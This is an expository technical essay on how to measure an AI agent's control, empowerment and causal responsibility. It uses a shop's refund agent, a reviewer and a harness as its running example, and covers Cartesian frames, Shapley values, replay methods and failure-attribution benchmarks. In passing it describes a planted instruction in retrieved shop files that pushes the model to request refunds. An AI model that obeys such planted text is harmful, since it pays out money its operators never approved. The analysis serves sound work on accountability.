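The pair can prevent a refund but can't ensure one, because the harness may lose the request. This table matches the model's own, except for the labels, once the duplicate columns in the model's table are merged.

If the agent also includes the harness, the environment can't change the outcome, because the payment service always pays an approved call. The table therefore has a single column. Only one of its two rows leads to a payment, so the agent's three parts together control refunds. Any one of them can prevent a refund, but all three are needed to ensure one.

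### Coarser descriptions

These tables record only whether the customer was paid. A more detailed description could also record what the model wrote. In that description, the model controls whether a refund is requested, because it can ensure a request by writing one and prevent it by refusing. In the coarser description, the model controls nothing, because no set of possible worlds corresponds to "the model requested a refund".

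The coarser description doesn't change the model's power over payments. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a post in Garrabrant's series on the framework, shows that if both descriptions can express an outcome, an agent can ensure or control that outcome in one exactly when it can in the other. Coarsening therefore removes an outcome from those an agent controls only when the coarser description can't express it.

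Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate coarsening with an agent that may ask for chocolate. The available fruit is either apples or oranges, and chocolate may or may not be available, which makes four columns. If the description records only how much the agent enjoys its snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the four columns merge into two. The resulting table has the same form as the refund table. The agent can prevent the better outcome by not asking, but can't ensure it.

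Observation depends more strongly on how detailed the description is. In a frame, an agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or give a fixed reply without thinking. The AI can observe whether the number is prime if the description leaves out heat, but not if the description includes it, because the AI has no option that always gives the correct answer while staying cool.

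### Subagents and moving the boundary

Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent an additive subagent of another if it faces the same environment but has fewer options. In their example, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. If she commits to not taking the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self. A permission setting can also work as a commitment. If the shop commits the reviewer to rejecting every call, the combined agent of model, reviewer and harness loses the row that led to a payment, so it can no longer ensure a refund, though it can still prevent one.

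A multiplicative subagent is one member of a team. Let f(x, y, z) be the result when the model outputs x, the reviewer gives verdict y and the harness handles the request in way z. The two frames are then:

- model and reviewer: options (x, y), environment z
- model alone: options x, environment (y, z)

The function f is the same in both, and only the reviewer's verdict has moved from the agent to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalizing the verdict, and the reverse internalizing it. They also prove that any subagent can be obtained by a commitment followed by an externalization. For instance, the shop could forbid the model and reviewer to pay more than £50, then treat the reviewer's verdict as part of the model's environment.

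This notation makes one form of frame-dependence exact: the ability to ensure a payment appears only when the agent includes all three parts.

### Worst cases and free options

An agent ensures an outcome only if it happens in every column, so a single column where it doesn't happen, however unlikely, means the agent can't ensure it. Suppose the model can repeat a failed request, each attempt independently has the usual 0.72 chance of success, and the payment service ignores duplicates. After ten attempts, there is still a 0.28¹⁰ chance, or about 3 in a million, that the customer hasn't been refunded, so the model can't ensure a refund.

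An agent can lose the ability to prevent an outcome just as easily. If an employee manually refunds one customer in a hundred, regardless of what the model writes, refusing no longer guarantees that no refund is paid. The model can then neither ensure nor prevent a refund, although its output still changes the probability of one by about 0.71.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in the series, extends the umbrella table with a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because no option changes the result in that column. What an agent controls therefore depends on which disasters the modeller includes. The framework also has an operation called assuming, which deletes columns, so we can say that the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, assuming no meteor strikes. How useful such a claim is depends on the assumption. For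 example, if we assume that every request gets through, even the model alone controls refunds.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) relaxes the definition with a probability threshold θ. An agent can "manage" an outcome if one of its actions brings it about with probability at least θ, given how the other agents behave. If we count the harness and reviewer as other agents with their usual rates, the model can bring about a refund with probability 0.72, so it manages the refund at θ = 0.7 but not at θ = 0.75. The parser repair raises that probability to 0.792, and the model would then manage the refund at both thresholds. Because the result depends on θ, anyone using this definition has to justify the value they choose.

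The framework also assumes that the agent can freely choose any of its options. This is doubtful for the combined agent of model, reviewer and harness, because some requests disappear through timeouts that nobody chooses. If the modeller moves timeouts back into the environment, the combined agent can no longer ensure a payment. Even without timeouts, the table shows only that some combination of choices leads to a refund. The model and reviewer might fail to coordinate on it, especially if the reviewer adapts its rule to the model's.

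Assuming free choice can also overstate an agent's power, because the agent may not know which option to choose. Suppose any message that contains a secret six-digit code produces a payment. If the columns include only the real code, one row contains that code, so the agent can "ensure" a payment even though it doesn't know the code. If there is a column for each of the million possible codes, no single guess works in all of them. The modeller therefore has to represent what the agent doesn't know in the environment's options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* allows the columns to be read as the agent's uncertainty.

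### Empowerment

A graded measure avoids the all-or-nothing answers. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's action A to the next state S′:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions, so empowerment depends on the state, those actions and the environment, but not on the agent's actual policy. An agent that fully controls a yes-or-no outcome has 1 bit of empowerment.

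We can write mutual information as the uncertainty about the next state before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the refund, let the state record only whether the customer is paid, and let r be the probability of a request. The chance of a payment is then 0.72r, and

I = h(0.72r) − r × h(0.72)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty about an event of probability x. The best mixture requests refunds about 42.4 per cent of the time, which gives 0.887 − 0.362 = 0.525 bit. A coin toss gives slightly less, 0.515 bit, because it makes more use of requests, whose results are less predictable than those of refusals.

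When an agent has many possible action sequences, a program has to find the best mixture of them. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing channel capacity, to find it.

| What belongs to the agent | Chance of payment after its best option for payment | Can ensure a refund | Can prevent a refund | Empowerment over payment |
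|---|---|---|---|---|
| model | 0.72 | no | yes | 0.525 bit |
| model and harness | 0.8 | no | yes | 0.618 bit |
| model and reviewer | 0.9 | no | yes | 0.763 bit |
| model, harness and reviewer | 1 | yes | yes | 1 bit |

Empowerment distinguishes the first three rows, which Cartesian frames treat alike, but it doesn't distinguish ensuring from preventing. If one action always led to a refund and the other led to one with probability 0.28, the agent could ensure a refund but couldn't prevent one, and its empowerment would again be 0.525 bit. A shop worried about fraud would care a great deal about the difference. Empowerment also doesn't depend on the stakes, so control over a £5 refund counts as much as control over a £5,000 one.

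### Empowerment and the boundary

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's empowerment as its influence on its own later observations. The definition is relative to an interface, which consists of the actions the agent can send and the observations it can receive. Suppose the harness returns "message received" after every output and never reports whether the customer was paid. The model then has zero empowerment over that interface, although its output still changes the chance of a payment by 0.72. To measure effects in the world, an evaluator has to measure the model's influence on a state it doesn't observe, such as whether the customer was paid.

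Over a long exchange, the agent and the environment influence each other, and ordinary mutual information would count both directions. Abel and colleagues therefore build on directed information, which adds up how much the actions so far reveal about each new observation, given the earlier observations:

Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Empowerment is the largest value of this sum that any available policy achieves. Removing policies, for example by limiting an agent's memory, therefore cannot increase empowerment.

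The interface is symmetric, so swapping actions and observations swaps the roles of agent and environment. Abel and colleagues call the influence of an agent's observations on its actions plasticity, and prove that this equals the environment's empowerment. However capable an agent is, it has no empowerment if its environment ignores it. In the refund system, how much the model can influence the reviewer's verdicts depends as much on the reviewer as on the model.

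They also prove that an agent can't maximize both quantities over the same period. In their example, a mouse walks along a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. Chance alone determines the light at one end of the corridor, the lever alone determines it at the other, and the rooms between change gradually. Where the mouse fully controls the light, it learns nothing about the random process outside by watching it. Garrabrant proves an all-or-nothing counterpart. If a frame's environment has at least one option, the agent can't observe an outcome that it controls. To observe it, the agent would need an option that makes the outcome false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is impossible.

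### Estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure what they call effective empowerment in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. This measure uses the agent's actual policy instead of the best mixture of actions, which ordinary empowerment uses, and averages the mutual information over the states the agent encounters. Their program, EELMA, estimates it from text logs without using the tasks' goals or rewards.

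Song and colleagues tested the program's estimates of effective empowerment in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the values directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes had little effective empowerment, while an agent that could push the boxes aside had much more. When the puzzles were made harder, agents achieved a smaller share of the theoretical maximum, and their rewards fell by a similar amount. Effective empowerment also correlated strongly with average performance in web browsing and tool use, which supports using it as a rough sign of general capability.

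Effective empowerment is a less reliable sign of how much an agent could do. If the refund model requests refunds for 80 per cent of damaged items and 20 per cent of the rest, its effective empowerment over the payment is 0.299 bit for damaged items and 0.424 bit for the others, or 0.361 on average. A model that always requested refunds for damaged items and never for the rest would score zero, because the state would fully determine its action, even though it would have the same options and make better decisions. The average is also below the 0.525 bit that the model could achieve, so an evaluator interested in worst-case misuse should look at the capacity.

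### Abilities and particular refunds

Control and empowerment both describe what an agent could do before anything happens, so neither identifies who caused a particular customer's refund. Abel and colleagues quote Capdepuy's remark that empowerment "is a potential quantity" and doesn't take the agent's actual controller into account. A model that refuses every customer has as much empowerment as one that pays half of them. If an employee then pays one of the refused customers by hand, the model didn't cause that payment, even though it had about half a bit of empowerment over it.

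The ability to prevent a refund doesn't identify the cause either. The model, the harness and the reviewer could each have stopped any ordinary refund, whether the model misread the message, the reviewer overlooked a mistake, or somebody planted an instruction in the shop's files. And a model that can't ensure refunds may still have caused the one that went out.

Effective empowerment is closer to actual behaviour because it compares the probability of what followed with and without knowledge of the action. For a damaged item, a request raises the probability of payment from the usual 0.576 to 0.72, which contributes log₂(0.72/0.576) = 0.32 bit if the customer is paid. But the calculation uses only the action and the result, so a payment would contribute the same 0.32 bit if the harness lost the request and an employee paid by hand as it would if the request went through the reviewer. To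 tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know what happened to the request and whether the customer would have been paid without it.

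## Attributing an outcome to steps and agents

After a refund has gone out, the shop may want to know which step or agent caused it. The answer depends on what an investigator substitutes for each step and what she holds fixed.

### Actual causes

The simplest test, called the "but-for" test, is whether the payment would have happened anyway. Suppose an employee goes through the complaints every evening and pays each customer the system hasn't paid. One customer gets a refund after the model requests it, the harness sends the call and the reviewer approves it. If the model had refused, the employee would have paid, so by this test the model's output didn't cause the payment. That can't be right, since the employee played no part in this refund.

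Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). By their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a way of fixing some other variables, under which a different value of X would have prevented the outcome. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome must still happen under this contingency or any part of it.
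3. No smaller set of variables within X meets the second condition.

In the example, the employee did not pay, and the investigator holds that fixed. A refusal by the model would then have left the customer unpaid, so the model's output is an actual cause. If the harness had instead lost the request and the employee had paid by hand, the output would not be a cause, because with the request lost it couldn't have affected the payment under any contingency.

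The output, the call and the approval are all actual causes of an ordinary refund in the case without the employee, because changing any one of them would have prevented the refund. The definition counts each as a full cause, so it doesn't attribute separate shares of the payment to them.

Hana Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) adds degrees of responsibility. X's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on X. Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five others had switched sides, the score would have been 6 to 5 and any one of the candidate's remaining supporters could have changed it. So k = 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, k = 0 for each of the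 six supporters, and each has a responsibility of 1.

These degrees aren't shares of a total, since eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to 11/6. For the refund, k = 0 for the output, the call and the approval, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the shop had two reviewers, needed approval from only one, and got it from both, each reviewer would have a responsibility of 1/2 and the model's output would still have 1.

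### Dividing an outcome with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does divide a total. Take the model and the reviewer as the players. Let v(S) be the probability of a payment if the players in the set S do what they did in the actual run and the others follow some baseline behaviour. Now let the players join S one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each player raises v on joining. For player i among n players, this gives

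φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i.

Suppose that in the baseline the model refuses and the reviewer rejects. A payment then requires both players, so v is 0 until the second one joins and 0.9 afterwards. The player who joins last adds the whole 0.9, and each player is last in half the orders, so each receives 0.45. The total is 0.9 because the harness still loses a tenth of requests. If the harness's delivery of the request counts as a third player, with losing the request as its baseline, the total is 1 and each player receives a third.

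Other baselines give very different answers for the same run. The usual behaviour in the table is for a customer with a damaged item.

| Model's baseline | Reviewer's baseline | Total | Model | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | rejects | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| refuses | usual: approves 80% of calls | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| usual: requests a refund 80% of the time | rejects | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
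| usual | usual | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.162 |

A player gets little credit if its baseline is close to what it actually did. If the baseline is the reviewer's usual behaviour, an approval adds almost nothing, because the reviewer would probably have approved anyway. The formula doesn't determine the baseline, so a manager has to choose one that fits her question. If she wants to know what was unusual about this refund, she should use usual behaviour as the baseline for both players. If the refund was a mistake and she wants to know whose error let it through, the natural baseline is what each player should have done, which is to refuse the refund or, for the reviewer, to reject it.

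Shapley values can also be the same for faults that need different repairs. If two faults cause a loss only together, each is assigned half the loss, and the engineer can prevent it by repairing either one. If each fault is enough to cause the loss on its own, each is still assigned half, but she has to repair both. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes the cases by giving each fault a responsibility of 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

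In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) treat the outcome as undesirable and set the baseline by assuming that everyone outside S does whatever makes it least likely. In their example, two cars approach a junction on a snowy road. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Suppose neither brakes, so they crash.

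- v(both) = 1
- v(first car only) = 0.6, because the second car now brakes but may slide
- v(second car only) = 0.2
- v(neither) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The first car's responsibility is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88, because nobody could have brought the risk below 0.12. Both cars did the same thing, but the measure assigns more responsibility to the first because its brakes were more likely to work.

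For a mistaken refund, this rule selects refusal and rejection as the baseline, which gives the model and the reviewer 0.45 each. Suppose the payment service also ignores a quarter of the reviewer's rejections. A rejected request then leads to a payment with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The model's share rises to ½ × 0.225 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5625 and the reviewer's falls to 0.3375. The rule does not account for the drawbacks of prevention. A reviewer who sees only the call would have had to reject every call to be sure of stopping this refund.

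### Re-running a recorded run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies interventions to recorded runs of language-model agents. Shah models a run as a structural causal model, a sequence of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. The state is everything the model read before it acted, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the message history. An analyst intervenes on one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the resulting outcomes with the original one. There are five kinds of intervention:

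- drawing the action again from the same model in the same state
- forcing a particular action
- replacing a tool's result
- editing the message history
- switching to a different model from that step onwards.

The attribution method relies on the first of these, which Shah calls resampling. It keeps all earlier steps fixed and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs when the agent makes the decision again.

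Resampling a step can credit it with the effect of a later one. Suppose a support agent greets a customer, decides on a refund and writes a confirmation. The customer isn't entitled to a refund, but the model grants one in 30 per cent of such cases and did so this time. For simplicity, assume every refund the model grants is paid. If the analyst resamples the decision, the chance of a wrong refund falls from 1 to 0.3. If she resamples the greeting, it also falls to 0.3, because the agent then makes the refund decision again, along with every other later choice. The greeting therefore appears to matter as much as the decision, although its wording is irrelevant.

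Shah resolves this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Resampling the confirmation leaves the chance of a wrong refund at 1, so the rule selects the decision. With too few re-runs, the rule can miss a late step that has a small effect. If resampling that step would correct the outcome only 5 per cent of the time, the probability that none of 20 re-runs corrects it is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and the rule would then select an earlier step.

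Resampling also measures how easily the model could have chosen differently, not how bad its choice was. If the retrieved text contains a planted instruction that makes the model request a refund 90 per cent of the time, resampling the decision lowers the chance of a payment only from 1 to 0.9, while replacing the planted text with clean text lowers it to 0.1. If a model makes the same mistake every time, resampling would show no effect at any step, so the analyst has to try other kinds of intervention before concluding that the model's decisions didn't matter.

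When two steps cause a failure only together, Shah uses Shapley values, with resampling as the baseline. In one test, a synthetic model has three steps, and the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The correct total is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q = 0.3 is the probability that a resampled step goes wrong. Each of the two steps should receive ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step and a sum of 0.909. Resampling one step at a time would overcount, giving 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later one is also redrawn, and 0.7 for the later step, for a total of 1.61.

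These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The paper is a preprint, and Shah checked the method against known answers only on synthetic models. The demonstrations with agents use mocked tools, which return prepared results without carrying out any real action. An exact re-run isn't always possible with a hosted model, because its output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah therefore reports how often the model repeats its recorded action.

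### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting a single step would have made a failed run succeed. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The step scores 1 if at least one of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Like the but-for test, this method can give several steps a score of 1. In a mistaken refund, correcting either the model's request or the reviewer's approval would have prevented the payment, so both steps score 1.

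A step scores 1 if any of three attempts succeeds, so chance can inflate the score. If the agent would succeed a fifth of the time on any re-run, an irrelevant step still has a 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 chance of scoring 1. Shah's confidence intervals show how large this chance variation is but don't remove it.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent, on tests of arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. The programming results contain an error, since the reported 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems listed. For the web and medical tests, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether each repair would have worked, rather than running it. They checked 30 repairs from each of these two tests by hand and confirmed 90.9 per cent for web search and 86.2 per cent for medical browsing.

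The prompt that asks for corrections also includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On the web-search test, the full method repaired only 21.9 per cent of failures, and removing the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points. Removing it made little difference in arithmetic and helped slightly in programming. Many of the web-search repairs may therefore show only that a model can write a better step when it knows the answer, which is weak evidence that the original step was at fault.

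### Decisions and infrastructure faults

An analyst who intervenes only on an agent's actions will find causes only among those actions. In one simulated case from *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026), an agent must decide whether to ship an order. The payment has gone through, but the confirmation message was lost, so the agent doesn't ship and the merchant loses $28. An analysis of the agent's steps concludes that it should have shipped at the start. Shipping then would have been better, but the agent had no evidence of the payment at the time.

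Sharma's causal model therefore also includes each delayed, duplicated or missing message as a variable that the analyst can repair. The loss of a policy π in the actual world w splits into three parts:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀)

Here w₀ is the same case with every message repaired, and π* is the best available policy that uses no privileged information. The first part is the effect of the infrastructure, the second is the effect of the policy, and the third is the loss that would have occurred even under π*. In the lost-message case, the first part accounts for the whole $28. Shapley values split it equally between the missing message and a message that arrived out of order at the bank, because repairing either would have prevented the loss.

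Sharma built 545 cases with known causes to test attribution methods. In 365, the cause was one or two faults added to a case that the policy otherwise handled without loss. In the other 180, the policy lost money through its own decisions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found the true cause.

| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough | Agent's decision | Re-runs per case |
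|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervene on agent steps only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| find the smallest set of messages to repair | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shapley values over messages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

The zeros in the top row follow from the method's design, as Sharma acknowledges, so they don't need an experiment. The experiment shows that $114,383.40 of losses from infrastructure faults were charged to the agent. The row doesn't test Shah's program, which can replace a tool's result, although its attribution method resamples only the model's actions. Repairing messages one at a time fails when either of two faults is enough to cause the loss, because the loss still occurs after one is repaired.

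When Sharma applied the split to ordinary simulated cases, infrastructure accounted for 75.1 per cent of the losses of a rule-based policy. For a policy that ships at the first sign of payment, infrastructure's contribution was −6.8 per cent. Faults helped that policy overall because some of the lost messages would have made it ship too early. These policies are all fixed programs, so every re-run is exact. Sharma didn't test a language model, and the percentages depend on how often the simulator produces each kind of fault.

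### Finding the decisive error in a log

Most attribution methods try to find the step where a failed run went wrong by reading its log, without re-running anything. The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones, whose runs are usually much longer. For each run, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In 2025, the best method found the exact step in about 14 per cent of runs.

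Accuracy has since risen a good deal. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model map how later steps use the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With GLM-5.2, this method finds the exact step in 52.7 per cent of all 184 runs and the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent. Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better language models. Deng and colleagues also ran the benchmark's original methods with current models, and one of those methods, a binary search through the log, reached 37.5 per cent.

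It isn't clear whether 52.7 per cent is the best result. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also claims the highest step accuracy, with gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the hand-built and generated subsets. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, claims gains of 9.19 and 5.65 points on the same subsets. Each paper measures its gains against its own choice of competing methods, so the gains can't be used to rank the three methods.

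*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such methods approximate an intervention. A language model draws a graph of which steps depended on which, proposes a decisive error, and then writes corrected versions of the steps. To score step i, the method combines the corrected steps up to and including i with the original steps after it, and a model predicts the outcome. The score is how much closer this prediction is to the right answer than the prediction when the corrections stop one step earlier. The later steps keep their original text, although in a real run they would have responded to the correction.

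Across six language models, DCFA found the exact step in an average of 44.79 per cent of the generated runs and 20.69 per cent of the hand-built ones. The best competing method found it in 32.28 and 16.67 per cent, respectively. DCFA did best on the generated runs with DeepSeek-R1-671B, finding the step in 53.17 per cent of them and in 22.41 per cent of the hand-built runs, or 80 of all 184 runs (43.5 per cent).

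Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and characters in each step. It found 90.86 per cent of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, but only 27.06 per cent of the errors in TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures. The two sets also differ in size and in other ways, but a developer with a real failure should expect something closer to the lower figure.

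A method can also score high because the labelled steps are often in the same position. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step is right 96 per cent of the time on one set of retail tasks, where many failures consist of something the agent didn't do. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on simple rules like this one.

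The labels depend on how the point of failure is defined. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that some runs have several plausible failure points, and that Who&When generally marks the first mistake. Shah's rule selects the last point at which another draw could have saved the run. For a mistaken refund, Who&When's definition selects the model's request, since correcting it would have prevented the payment. If the reviewer is a language model that rejects a fifth of such calls, Shah's rule selects the reviewer's approval. The two rules select different agents, although both selections are consistent with what would have happened.

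### Limits of re-running

As in the coin-flip example, to answer a question about one particular case, the analyst must keep the original random draws. If she takes a case in which the refund was paid and re-runs it from the model's output onwards with fresh draws, but changes nothing else, only 72 per cent of the re-runs end in a payment. The apparent drop of 28 points is due to chance. Sharma can keep the draws exactly, because the simulated policies and faults are deterministic. Shah leaves this to future work, because random draws are hard to match once two conversations have diverged.

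Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services also limit what a re-run can compare, and that a text log isn't enough to reconstruct them. If the analyst re-ran the refund agent against the live payment service, it might send customers more money. If she uses a mocked service, the result depends on how she programmed it. For example, with a mock reviewer that approves every call, a refund request leads to a payment 90 per cent of the time instead of 72 per cent. The customer is also part of the environment, and nobody knows how he would have replied to a message he never received.

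Re-runs of old cases also don't account for how other agents would adapt. Suppose the shop switches to a model that requests refunds only for damaged items. Re-runs with the reviewer's old rule predict that 72 per cent of requests will lead to payments. But if the reviewer approves the share of requests it believes are justified, it will eventually approve them all, and the figure will rise to 90 per cent.

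Even a perfect re-run wouldn't establish who is accountable. Suppose two refunds went through the same steps, one for a customer with a damaged item and one for a customer who had no right to the money. With refusal and rejection as the baseline, the model and the reviewer each receive 0.45 in both cases, but only the second refund needs explaining. It is a mistake because it breaks the shop's rule about who should be paid, and that rule isn't part of the causal calculation. Mu and Najib say they aren't formalising moral responsibility, and Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA to decide accountability without human oversight.

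The person answerable for a mistake may not appear in the log. A manager who let the model make refunds without a limit is also an actual cause of the mistaken payment, if the causal model includes her decision. So are the engineer who connected the payment service and many people who did their jobs properly. To pick out the manager, the shop has to know that setting a limit was her duty. It also has to know what the reviewer received in order to interpret the reviewer's 0.45. If the reviewer received only the call, it could not have detected the mistake, and the shop should ask who decided not to include the customer's message.
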